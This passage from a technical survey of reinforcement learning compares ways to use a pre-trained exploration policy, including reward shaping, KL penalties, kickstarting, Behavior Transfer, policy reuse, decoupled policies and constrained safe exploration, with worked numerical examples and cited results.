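In the discounted sum over an episode of N steps, every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, leaving γ^N·Φ_N − Φ_0. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ_0, which depends only on where the agent started.

Suppose the lamp's state has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. The agent gains 0.99 for going to the lamp, then loses 0.01 at every step it stays there. Those losses, discounted, add up to 0.99, so watching the lamp forever is worth 0 and the goal is the best choice again.

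*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most intrinsic rewards do not have this form. A novelty bonus, for example, depends on the agent's whole history, not only on its current state. The conversion that Forbes and colleagues use can handle such bonuses as long as they do not depend on the agent's later actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that this conversion in effect gives the agent the bonuses during the episode and subtracts their total at the last step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a broader family of conversions, called GRM, and proves that it includes every potential-based method that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

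The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly the agent finds it. One reason to expect slow learning is the large deduction at the end of the episode. When γ is 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 received 100 steps before the end requires a deduction of about 0.27 to cancel it exactly in the discounted return. An agent that explored successfully therefore receives a large negative reward at the last step, and must learn through its value function that its earlier behaviour caused it.

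A more basic problem is that if the agent has found no extrinsic reward and predicts the deduction correctly, every policy looks equally good and it has no reason to explore. The bonus can encourage exploration only while the agent's value estimates are wrong, and its effect weakens as the agent gets better at predicting its return. That may still be enough, and the conversion sometimes sped up training in DoorKey and Cliff Walking.

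C-BET does not need this conversion at transfer because its frozen logits already leave the best policy unchanged. The logits do cause a delay, but correcting the reward would not shorten it.

### Penalising distance from a pre-trained policy

Another common approach penalises the task policy π for moving away from a pre-trained policy π_0. The agent maximises its expected return minus β times the KL divergence D(π‖π_0). The method comes from control theory, and researchers now use it widely to train language models, where π_0 is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

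The penalty has an exact solution that shows how close it is to C-BET's rule. Take a single state in which each action a has a known value Q(a). The agent chooses probabilities that maximise

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − β·Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π_0(a))

while keeping their sum at 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so the quantity Q(a) − β·log(π(a)/π_0(a)) has to be the same for all actions. Solving for π(a) gives

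π\*(a) ∝ π_0(a)·exp(Q(a)/β)

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, state the same formula for language models, with the reward for a complete response in place of Q. If π_0 is the exploration policy σ(f_i), the logits of π\* are f_i + Q/β. This is C-BET's sum, with Q/β in the place of f_e. (In a task with several steps, Q must also include the penalties the agent will pay later.)

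f_e can grow as large as the task requires, but Q/β cannot. Huang and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy's log-probability for any action differs from the reference's by at most R/β. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, an action's probability can grow by a factor of up to about 22,000. With β at 1, the factor is at most 2.7, so a probability of 0.001 under π_0 can rise to no more than 0.0027, however good the action is.

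If f_i favours the wrong action by d logits, the two actions become equally likely when the right one's Q-value is higher by βd. For a preference of 2 logits, the required gap is 0.2 when β is 0.1 and 2 when β is 1. A gap of 2 is impossible in a task whose total reward is at most 1.

The penalty adds up over a sequence of actions. If outcomes are certain and the agent does not discount, the derivation also applies to whole sequences, and the probability of a sequence under π\* is proportional to its probability under π_0 times exp(return/β). Under the wrong bias in the five-choice task, π_0 completes the chain with probability 1 in 41,500. If the reward for success is 1, the best policy under the penalty reaches the goal in more than 99.9% of episodes when β is 0.05, 35% when β is 0.1, and 0.4% when β is 0.2. More training does not improve these figures, because they describe the best policy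 for the penalised objective. A C-BET agent with the same bias could in principle approach 100%.

The penalty can also preserve a harmful habit. Suppose f_i gives toggling the vase a logit 2 higher than each of two alternatives that are worth the same to the task. Reducing the probability of toggling it to 1% requires a penalty for breakage of about 5.9β. With a smaller penalty for breakage, the agent keeps breaking vases with a probability above 1% for as long as β stays constant.

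Before the first reward, all Q-values are zero and π\* equals π_0, so the KL penalty pulls the agent back to the exploration policy whenever random updates move it away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an action with zero probability under π_0 remains unavailable. A softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability, but the same text notes that a whole sequence of actions can still be extremely unlikely.

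### How quickly to withdraw a teacher

*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed comparison of schedules for such a penalty. A new agent, the student, learns from its own rewards and is also penalised for differing from a trained teacher in the states the student visits. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the two policies, which equals, apart from a constant, the KL divergence D(π_0‖π), with the policies in the opposite order from the formula above. It grows without limit as the student's probability for one of the teacher's favoured actions approaches zero, so a strong penalty makes it particularly hard for the student to stop taking such an action altogether.

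Schmitt and colleagues trained a large network on 30 three-dimensional tasks, including mazes, foraging and laser tag, using a smaller trained network as its teacher. The teacher scored 39.7 on a scale where 100 is human performance.

| Weight of the teacher, β | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
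| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 by 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 by 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted during training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

With a constant weight, the student started much faster than an agent without a teacher, but then stalled just above the teacher's level and finished about 11 points below that agent. An experiment that stopped after a billion frames would not have shown this. Withdrawing the teacher within about the first tenth of training gave the best results, but two of the six decaying schedules still ended slightly below learning from scratch. Each schedule has only one score, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

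The last row shows population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and weaker ones copy the network weights and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes. This method adjusted the teacher's weight based on the agents' results, reducing it to almost nothing after about 2 billion frames. It saved the researchers from testing schedules one by one, but required training a whole population.

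The same method also reduced the influence of a useless teacher. In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues gave the student a specialist teacher for each task, with a separate weight for each teacher. One specialist had learned almost nothing because its version of laser tag had only one opponent and therefore very sparse rewards. That teacher's weight quickly fell to zero, and the student mastered the task using what it had learned from the specialist for three opponents. This is encouraging for misaligned exploration policies, but the student had another good source of reward. If the only teacher is misleading and no agent in the population finds a reward, the agents' results provide no basis for preferring one weight over another.

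### Resetting or dropping the reference policy

A constant penalty can also stall the training of language models. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model for an unusually long time on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They gave the KL penalty a very small weight, β = 0.0001, but it could still come to dominate the loss as the model moved away from its starting point, and the updates shrank. To fix this, they periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser.

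If training has converged before a reset, the formula for π\* gives a new reference of π_0·exp(Q/β), up to scaling. Converging again from there multiplies it by exp(Q/β) once more, so two rounds are equivalent to one round with half the β, and three rounds to one with a third of it. In the five-choice task with a β of 0.2, the best success rate would rise from 0.4% to 35% after one reset and to about 99% after two. However, the agent would have to converge each time, and it would have very few successes to learn from in the first round.

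*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether a schedule that lowers β could replace resets. The schedule kept the original reference and divided β by the number of the current round, so that both methods had the same optimal policy in theory. It clearly improved on a constant β but did not match the resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the model close to the good behaviour it found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty only gives it more freedom. For exploration, the equivalent would be to replace the exploration policy with the agent's current policy as the reference once the agent has begun to succeed at the task. A reset before the first success would achieve little, because the new reference would be nearly the same as the old one.

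In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model's programming scores suddenly dropped, and progress resumed after they reset the reference. However, they always reset the optimiser at the same time, and in later runs they also changed the training data, the rewards or the length of responses, so their results do not isolate the effect of resetting the reference.

Other groups drop the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason has to move far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues think this argument mainly applies to models without prior fine-tuning. Their model could already reason coherently, and in their tests a small penalty also kept its outputs from becoming too uniform. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when β is zero, the objective makes no reference to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the loss of earlier abilities.

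A teacher's guidance can also end for some decisions before others. *GIFT* (2026) keeps the weight of the guidance constant but applies it to fewer and fewer positions in a language model's output, until only reinforcement learning remains. The equivalent for C-BET would be to remove f_i in selected states. In the calculation with two wrong choices, this worked far better than using a single α, but C-BET would still need a way to select the states.

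### When loosening makes an agent forget

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that agents often lose useful abilities early in training, before they reach the part of the task where they need them. This counts against weakening a pre-trained policy early, which all the evidence so far has favoured.

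An agent can forget skills it already has because at first it sees only the states close to the start, and training on them changes a network that also controls its behaviour further on. In one example, a robot arm can already pick up an object but now has to open a drawer first. While it learns to open the drawer, it forgets how to pick up the object and has to relearn this almost from the beginning.

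Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge from the seventh room onwards, then had it learn the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in the seventh room fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the seventh room again, but never returned to its original level. Agents that kept rehearsing their old behaviour on stored states from pre-training retained the skill and earned higher returns.

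The effect was even stronger with a simulated robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a row and had already learned the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, the arm did no better than one that learned from scratch. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained arm with rehearsal let it complete all four tasks in 80% of attempts.

In NetHack, a complex dungeon game, the best results came from a kickstarting penalty, which penalizes the agent for departing from its pre-trained policy. The pre-trained agent scored about 5,000 points, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score. Fine-tuning with the penalty raised it above 10,000. The penalty's weight started at 0.5 and was multiplied by 0.99998 at each training step, so it halved about every 35,000 steps.

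However, the same kind of penalty failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues explain that it also held the agent to the pre-trained policy in the early states, where that policy had never learned what to do. Rehearsal worked because it applied only to states from pre-training. They also warn that such methods can do harm when the pre-trained policy is poor, by stopping the agent from improving on it. An agent with a misaligned exploration policy is in this situation.

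The timing of practice helps explain why the two sets of results differ. The student in the kickstarting experiments practised all 30 tasks from the beginning, so it could learn from the teacher before the penalty disappeared. In the other experiments, the agent reached the relevant states only after the damage had occurred. How long to keep a pre-trained policy therefore depends on how soon the agent reaches the states where that policy is useful. Both studies used policies trained to perform tasks, so neither shows how much of a policy trained only to explore is worth keeping.

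C-BET avoids part of this problem because f_i is frozen, so training cannot overwrite it. But lowering α brings the problem back more abruptly. A kickstarted student has copied the teacher's behaviour into its own network and can keep it after the penalty is gone. In C-BET, training does not push f_e to copy what f_i already supplies, so the agent loses that behaviour as soon as α falls, even in rooms it has not yet reached.

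## Using the exploration policy only to collect experience

Adjusting the weight of exploration is difficult partly because a single policy has to both explore and perform the task. A designer can separate these jobs by letting an exploration policy choose some of the actions during training while a task policy learns from the results. EIPO also keeps two policies, but it adjusts one according to the other's task return. In most of the methods below, the task policy only learns from the experience the exploration policy collects.

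### Learning from another policy's actions

Q-learning makes this separation possible. After an action a in state s, it updates its estimate by

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + step size × [r + γ·max_b Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)]

The update needs only the action, the reward and the next state, so it doesn't matter which policy chose the action. The term max_b Q(s',b) estimates the return from acting as well as possible from s' onwards, even if the exploration policy does something else next. If an exploration policy in DoorKey crosses the goal tile on its way to the key, the task policy learns that stepping onto the goal is worth 1, but it doesn't learn to favour picking up keys. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy if it stores a separate value for each state and action and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

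A bad exploration policy still wastes samples, but the designer can limit how many. In the chain of five choices, suppose the exploration policy runs half of the episodes and a random policy runs the other half. If the exploration policy prefers the wrong action by 2 logits at every choice, the first success takes 64 episodes on average, twice as long as with random actions alone. Under C-BET's rule, it would take 41,500 episodes. If the exploration policy instead prefers the right action by 2 logits at every choice, the first success takes 3.6 episodes on average, compared with 1.9 under C-BET's rule.

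How long each policy stays in control also matters. If control switches between the two policies at random before every choice, the wait is about 350 episodes with the bad exploration policy, because only 1 episode in 32 runs entirely without it.

### Behavior Transfer

Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, tested this approach on a large scale with Behavior Transfer. They first trained an agent on each Atari game for 16 billion frames without the game's score, using the Never Give Up (NGU) reward. One part of this reward is high for observations unlike any from the current episode. It resets every episode, so it does not fade during training. The other part, based on RND, multiplies the first, up to a fixed limit, when an observation is also unfamiliar over the longer term.

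They then froze the resulting policy and trained a new agent on the game's score. The new agent is a version of R2D2, which combines Q-learning with a network that has a memory of earlier observations. The frozen policy affects the new agent's experience in two ways.

During a *flight*, the frozen policy chooses every action. At each step outside a flight, the algorithm starts one with a small probability, redrawn each episode and never above 0.1. It then draws the flight's length from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of n steps is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of flights last a single step, 6% last ten steps or more, and 0.6% last a hundred or more, unless the episode ends first. Between flights, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one. Campos and colleagues keep the random actions because the frozen policy alone might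 never try some actions.

The agent also has an extra action that follows the frozen policy for one step. The agent learns a Q-value for this action as it does for the others, and chooses it when its value is highest. The algorithm stores that step twice, once under the extra action and once under the ordinary action that the frozen policy chose, so the agent also learns the ordinary action's value.

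The extra action lets the agent rely on the frozen policy in some states and ignore it in others, which C-BET's single weight α does not allow. The action remains available at evaluation, so the frozen policy can still contribute to the final behaviour, but only where the agent estimates that this will earn more task reward. In the games where Campos and colleagues recorded use of the extra action, the agent chose it most often early in training and gradually less after that.

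### Results in Atari games

The frozen NGU policy played many games well, although it had never trained on the game score. Its median result over 57 games was 82, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. In five games, it did no better than random play.

The table shows median scores on the same scale after 5 billion frames of training with rewards. One of the agents without transfer explores by repeating a random action for a random length of time.

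| Agent | All 57 games | Six hard exploration games |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 with single random actions | 490 | 32 |
| R2D2 with repeated random actions | 418 | 104 |
| Behavior Transfer, NGU policy | 539 | 193 |
| Behavior Transfer, RND policy | 572 | 145 |

The benefit was greatest where rewards are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge, R2D2 scored about 1,500 and Behavior Transfer with the NGU policy scored about 12,100. The agents without transfer received no extra training to match the 16 billion frames of pre-training, so the table shows the benefit of already having a pre-trained policy, without counting the frames used to train it.

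Campos and colleagues also tested the two components separately in 12 games. The median score was 196 without transfer, 224 with either component alone and 368 with both. The effect of each component depended on the game. In Space Invaders, flights raised the score from 3,600 to 30,700, while the extra action alone had no effect. In Frostbite, neither component had much effect alone, but together they nearly doubled the score.

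The medians don't show how much the results varied between games. With the NGU policy, the average score was below that of ordinary R2D2 in 31 of the 57 games. Many of these differences are tiny, and each average comes from only three runs, but the score fell from about 6,100 to 1,500 in James Bond and from 189,000 to 87,000 in Seaquest. In James Bond, flights alone lowered the score to 1,600 and the extra action alone to 4,000. These agents were still behind after 5 billion frames, even though in theory a bad flight only wastes time.

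### When the task conflicts with the frozen policy

Campos and colleagues then changed the rewards in two games and kept the same frozen policies. In Ms Pacman, the agent now earned points only for eating vulnerable ghosts. In Hero, it earned points only for rescuing trapped miners, with 1,000 points for each. Harder versions added a penalty of 10 points for each dot eaten in Ms Pacman and 300 for each wall dynamited in Hero.

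| Task | Frozen policy alone | R2D2 from scratch | Fine-tuned policy | Behavior Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman, normal score | 1,360 | 11,407 | 8,359 | 10,984 |
| Ghosts only | 146 | 8,375 | 8,356 | 8,789 |
| Ghosts, with penalty for dots | −898 | 2,836 | 1,891 | 7,868 |
| Hero, normal score | 9,298 | 43,762 | 46,848 | 42,675 |
| Miners only | 1,351 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,665 |
| Miners, with penalty for walls | −1,473 | 2,677 | 700 | 3,547 |

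Behavior Transfer scored highest in all four modified tasks, including the two where the frozen policy lost points. It made little difference under the normal scoring, where frequent small rewards already guide the agent.

Fine-tuning copies the frozen policy's whole network and trains all of it on the task. It did worse than learning from scratch in both tasks with penalties. Its score of 700 in Hero is what an agent would get for rescuing one miner and dynamiting one wall. Campos and colleagues found that pre-trained weights often sped up early learning but lowered final scores. Copying all but the network's last layers worked better across the 57 games than copying the whole network. They suggest this is because a partial copy is less sensitive to a mismatch between the frozen policy and the task.

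Campos and colleagues explain that a policy with a negative score can help because, when intermediate rewards are misleading, the agent has to commit to an exploration strategy for longer to find the real ones. For instance, an agent penalized for dynamiting walls learns to leave them alone, including those it must remove to reach a miner, but a flight continues regardless of the penalty. Commitment alone may account for some of the benefit, since repeating random actions raised the score in the harder Ms Pacman task to 4,018. In the harder Hero task, however, it gave only 2,155, less than learning from scratch.

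A flight also makes distant states easier to reach, because a single decision to start one can replace many correct decisions by the learner. Suppose the agent needs 20 particular moves to reach a distant room. If it picks at random among four actions, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. If the frozen policy makes each of those moves with probability 0.9, a flight that lasts long enough reaches the room 12% of the time. About 3% of flights last 20 steps or more, so about 1 in 260 flights from the starting point reaches the room. The frozen policy may not move toward the reward there, but flights end at random moments, so the learner sometimes takes over close to the reward and needs only a few moves of its own to find it.

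C-BET would reach the same room more often, because f_i influences every step. It would also bias the learner against the last few moves if they lead away from whatever f_i favours. Which method finds the reward sooner depends on how many of f_i's choices are wrong and where they occur. Nobody has compared the two directly. The nearest substitute for C-BET in the table is fine-tuning, which starts from the same behaviour but can overwrite it.

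These tasks also tested only one kind of misalignment, a change in rewards. Each frozen policy stayed in the game where it had learned, whereas C-BET transfers its policy to new environments. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that Behavior Transfer assumes a flight will produce meaningful behaviour from any state, which is a stronger assumption in an unfamiliar environment.

### Choosing between old policies and the new one

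Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, had already used old policies to guide a Q-learner. Under their π-reuse rule, the agent follows an old policy with probability ψ at each step and otherwise follows the policy it is learning, which it updates either way. In their experiments, ψ started at 1 in each episode and fell by 5% per step, so the two policies were equally likely to act after about 14 steps.

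The rule was tested in a simulated office of 24 by 21 cells, where a robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal within 100 steps. The old policies had been trained to reach other goals. When an old policy's goal was in the same room as the new goal, the average discounted reward per episode passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled at around 0.2. With two old policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch.

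The measure behind this result includes the steps that the old policy chose, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that bad guidance damaged learning. Fernández and Veloso used a discount factor of 0.95, so walking 14 steps the wrong way and 14 back would reduce the reward for reaching the goal to about a quarter. An agent could therefore have a low average even if its own policy was already excellent. The experiment shows that using a bad policy to collect data lowers the reward earned during collection, but not how good the learned policy was.

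Their second algorithm, PRQ-Learning, learns which policies are worth following. Before each episode it chooses among several old policies and the new one with probabilities proportional to exp(τ·W), where W is a policy's average reward so far and τ grows by 0.05 per episode. If two policies have average rewards of 0.2 and 0.05, the better one is 4.5 times as likely to be chosen after 200 episodes and about three million times as likely after 2,000. When all the old policies were unsuitable, the agent learned about as well as a greedy agent that didn't use them.

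Before the first reward, every W is zero, so PRQ-Learning cannot distinguish good guidance from bad. Random starting positions probably made the first reward easier to find in the office, since the robot sometimes started near the goal. Fernández and Veloso (2012) emphasise in a later article, *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*, that their method does not assume that transferred knowledge will help. The method also chooses at every step whether to use an old policy, whereas a flight in Behavior Transfer continues until its time runs out or the episode ends.

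*ExTra* (Santara, Madan and colleagues, 2019) restricts transfer further, to the exploratory steps of ε-greedy Q-learning. In those steps, the agent favours actions whose rewards and consequences resemble those of the best actions in an earlier task. In gridworlds, performance declined gradually as the earlier task became less similar to the new one. But calculating the resemblance requires the rewards and transition probabilities of both environments, which an agent exploring a new environment does not have.

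### Exploring and learning the task at the same time

*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) does not use pre-training. Its method, DEEP, trains an exploration policy on a count-based bonus and a task policy on the extrinsic reward, using the same stored experience for both. To choose an action, DEEP multiplies the two policies' probabilities and rescales them, so both policies influence every action, with no switch between them. This is equivalent to summing their logits, as C-BET does.

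C-BET's f_e learns only to complement f_i, whereas DEEP's task policy learns off-policy to perform well alone, so the designer can drop the exploration policy after training. DEEP's exploration policy also keeps learning, so it favors a detour less as the detour becomes familiar. DEEP draws several candidate actions from the task policy and uses the exploration policy to choose among them. An action that the task policy rates very low is therefore unlikely to be a candidate, however novel its result.

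Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP with eight runs on each of four simulated control tasks, both in the original form and in a version with sparse rewards and fewer helpful starting positions. DEEP never did worse than the same learning algorithm without it, and learned much faster in the sparse versions. By contrast, adding the bonus to the reward made learning worse in two of the original tasks and two of the sparse ones.

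They also built a corridor designed to defeat DEEP. It has a tiny goal near the start, which an agent easily finds by wandering but tends to miss if it heads for unexplored areas. The algorithm found the goal sooner without DEEP, but still found it eventually with DEEP. Here the misaligned exploration policy delayed learning but did not prevent it.

### Handing over control

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an existing policy called the guide acts for the first h steps of each episode, and the learner acts for the rest. At first the guide controls the whole episode. Each time their combined performance reaches a threshold, h decreases, until the learner acts alone.

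This turns a long search into a series of short ones. Suppose a task takes twenty correct choices in a row and a guide can make them all. The learner starts at the last choice and has to find only that one, which takes two episodes on average. Once it knows that choice, it takes over one step earlier and again needs about two episodes. Learning all twenty this way takes about 40 episodes, compared with about a million for an agent that chooses at random until its first success.

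Uchendu and colleagues prove a similar improvement for a simplified version of their method, provided the guide visits the states along the best route often enough. The guide doesn't have to choose the right actions in those states, so an exploration policy could be useful as a guide even if it never earned any reward. But a badly misaligned one would visit those states too rarely for the guarantee to be useful. In the five-choice task, a guide with a bias of 2 logits towards the wrong actions reaches the final choice only about once in 5,000 episodes.

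The threshold can also keep the learner from ever getting control. If the guide never earns a reward and the threshold is above zero, h never decreases. The method does assume a guide that performs better than random. Uchendu and colleagues also describe a variant that draws h at random, which would give the learner a turn regardless of performance.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) trains two policies across many tasks. In a new task with n episodes, the exploration policy acts for the first k, and the second policy acts for the remaining n − k, using a record of what happened earlier. During training, the exploration policy learns from the returns the second policy later gets, so it learns to collect information useful for the tasks. This removes much of the reason for exploration to work against the task, but unlike C-BET's pre-training, it requires task rewards.

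### Passing the lesson back to a base policy

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) introduces IRPO, a method that does more than share data. Each round starts by making several copies of a base policy. Each copy acts in the environment and takes N training steps on its own intrinsic reward, moving away from the base policy. IRPO then measures how a small change to each copy's final parameters would affect its task reward. It uses the chain rule to work backwards through the N steps and find the change to the base policy that would have improved that reward. Copies that earn more task reward get more weight in the update to the base policy, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

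Cho and Tran give an example with two parameters, in which the task reward is highest at (0, 0) and the intrinsic reward at (0, −2). The base policy should end up at the point from which N steps towards (0, −2) lead to (0, 0). If N is 5 and each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, that point is about (0, 4.1). The base policy thus learns to compensate for the exploration that follows, much as f_e compensates for f_i in C-BET. Misalignment can still limit the result, because IRPO returns the policy reached after the N exploratory steps and can find the best policy only if some starting point leads there.

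Over ten runs in each of nine environments, IRPO had the highest final performance in seven and roughly tied with one or two other methods in the other two. Its intrinsic rewards encouraged the agent to spread out, which suits these environments because most are mazes. When Cho and Tran used random intrinsic rewards instead, performance fell in one maze and stayed about the same in another, with more variation between runs. Like the other methods, IRPO can't pass anything back until one of its exploratory policies finds a task reward.

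### When the two policies differ too much

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) separates the two policies completely. One policy chooses every action during training and maximises the reward r_e + λ·r_i. The other learns from that experience using only the extrinsic reward, and acts only at evaluation.

The Hallway task was designed so that exploration and reward conflict. The agent starts at the left end and earns 1 for reaching a goal to the right, then 1 more for every ten steps it stays there. Moving right or staying still costs 0.01. In some versions the hallway continues beyond the goal, so an agent that seeks novelty has a reason to leave the goal. The experiments also used DeepSea, a grid where the reward is in the far corner and exploration leads towards it.

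The table shows returns averaged over all of training and over five runs. All results use a count-based bonus. The two numbers after "Hallway" are the numbers of cells before and after the goal. A2C is an on-policy algorithm and DQN is a form of Q-learning.

| Method | DeepSea, 10 rows | Hallway 10–10 | Hallway 20–20 | Hallway 30–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, A2C | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
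| Two policies, A2C | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Two policies, DQN | 0.98 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

Separate policies helped A2C in the two longer hallways, but DQN failed in all three. Even a return of 0.85 in the shortest hallway is far from optimal. An agent would get exactly that by walking to the goal and then stepping back and forth, which is what most of the single-policy agents learned to do. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that these agents rarely discovered the reward for staying because each step of staying carries a small penalty.

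The main technical difficulty is that the task policy learns from situations that the exploration policy chose. To use A2C with another policy's data, Schäfer and colleagues multiply each update by an importance weight, the action's probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the exploration policy. The weight is 90 if those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, and about 0.011 if they are reversed. A few actions that the exploration policy rarely takes can therefore dominate the updates, while most of the experience has almost no effect. In one DeepSea task, unstable weights seemed to coincide with sudden drops in return, and limiting the size of the weights did not solve the problem. Cho and Tran had similar trouble when they replaced IRPO's backward calculation with importance weights. Final performance was poor and varied widely between runs.

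DQN needs no such weights, but its value estimates are unreliable for actions that the exploration policy rarely tries. If it overestimates one of these actions, the task policy would choose it, but the exploration policy may never try it and so never collect the experience needed to correct the estimate. Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning reduces this problem by letting the learner gather more and more of its own experience, and Behavior Transfer reduces it by limiting how often flights begin.

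Schäfer and colleagues also trained the exploration policy on its bonus alone, which is closer to using a policy from task-free pre-training. This made the two policies differ more. The task policy learned less well in the 20–20 hallway, but it still solved DeepSea even though the exploration policy never earned high returns there. Adding a KL penalty kept the policies closer together and made the returns steadier. But holding the task policy close to a misaligned exploration policy brings back some of the bias that separating them was meant to remove.

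### Harm during data collection

Learning off-policy does not prevent harm while the exploration policy is acting, and flights can make repeated harm harder to prevent than it is in C-BET. Suppose the frozen policy toggles the vase with probability 0.79, as in the earlier example. In C-BET, f_e can gradually learn to counteract f_i and make breakage rare, but in Behavior Transfer, penalties change the learner's Q-values without affecting the frozen policy during a flight. If the frozen policy is in control at one in ten encounters with a vase, flights alone will break it in about 8% of encounters until the designer turns them off, however long training continues.

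The same disregard for penalties probably helped in Hero, where dynamiting a wall loses points but can open the way to a miner. A flight doesn't distinguish between a penalty worth accepting and an injury to a bystander. PRQ-Learning can at least choose an old policy less often when penalties lower its average reward, and DEEP's task policy can stop proposing a harmful action, but in both cases the harm has to happen first. Outside a simulator, the designer needs some protection in place from the first step, such as a guide policy already known to be safe.

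## Safety constraints and guides during exploration

Neither a decaying weight nor a separate task policy prevents harm at the start, when exploration most influences the agent's actions and the agent hasn't yet learned what to avoid. In the earlier vase example, suppose the agent faces one vase per episode and f_e stays at zero while α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes. The agent would break about 570 vases, 344 of them in the first 500 episodes. Without any bias, it would still break 333 in total, because random actions can also break vases.

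### A limit on expected cost

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually starts from the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost c and a limit d, and the agent has to

maximise E[Σ γ^t·r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t·c_t] ≤ d

The designer can therefore say how many broken vases are acceptable without deciding how much reward a vase is worth.

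The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. If J_r is a policy's expected return and J_c its expected cost, the problem becomes

max over π, min over ν ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − ν·(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier ν is the price of one unit of cost. Training improves the policy at the current price and then adjusts the price:

ν ← max(0, ν + step size × (J_c(π) − d))

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it, much as EIPO's η rises when the bonus reduces task reward.

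Suppose that breaking a vase saves the agent time worth 0.5 in reward, the limit is 0.1 vases per episode, the penalty ν starts at zero and the step size is 0.01. The agent breaks the vase in every episode, and ν rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.009 each time, passing 0.5 only after 56 broken vases. The agent then goes around the vase, and ν falls by 0.001 per episode. After about five episodes, ν is below 0.5 and the agent breaks the vase again. In the long run, the agent breaks a vase in one episode out of ten, which is the limit.

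The early damage occurs because ν can rise only after the policy has exceeded the limit. The limit permits the later damage because it applies to an average. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe contacts in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical Lagrangian methods satisfy the constraint only on average or asymptotically, and allow violations during training.

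### A guide that explores within the limit

Yang and colleagues designed SaGui, short for "safe guide", for a setting similar to task-free pre-training. The guide first explores a controlled environment, such as a simulator or laboratory, where it receives costs but no task reward. It may cause harm there, but once the agent moves to the real task, its expected cost must stay within the limit.

The guide learns with a Lagrangian version of SAC, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards varied actions. Its auxiliary reward is the distance between successive states, which for a robot means how far it moves in one step, rather than a novelty bonus. A guide trained with only the reward for varied actions was also safe, but it covered a much smaller area, and its student needed more experience to perform well.

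At transfer, the agent has new observations, such as the direction of the goal. A mapping removes them and passes the rest to the guide. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the source environment is also safe in the target under three conditions. The available actions must be the same, the target's cost limit must be no stricter, and any two situations that the mapping makes identical must have the same expected future cost for every action and policy. The last condition is demanding because the mapping must keep any information that affects expected future cost, such as whether the floor is wet.

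A new policy, the student, then learns the task. SaGui adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence D(π‖π_0) between the student π and the guide π_0, and sets β equal to ν. If the student's estimated cost exceeds the limit, ν grows and the student imitates the guide more closely. Once the student is safe, ν shrinks and the task reward matters more. In the tests, using a constant or linearly decaying β instead made no difference to safety but slowed the student's learning.

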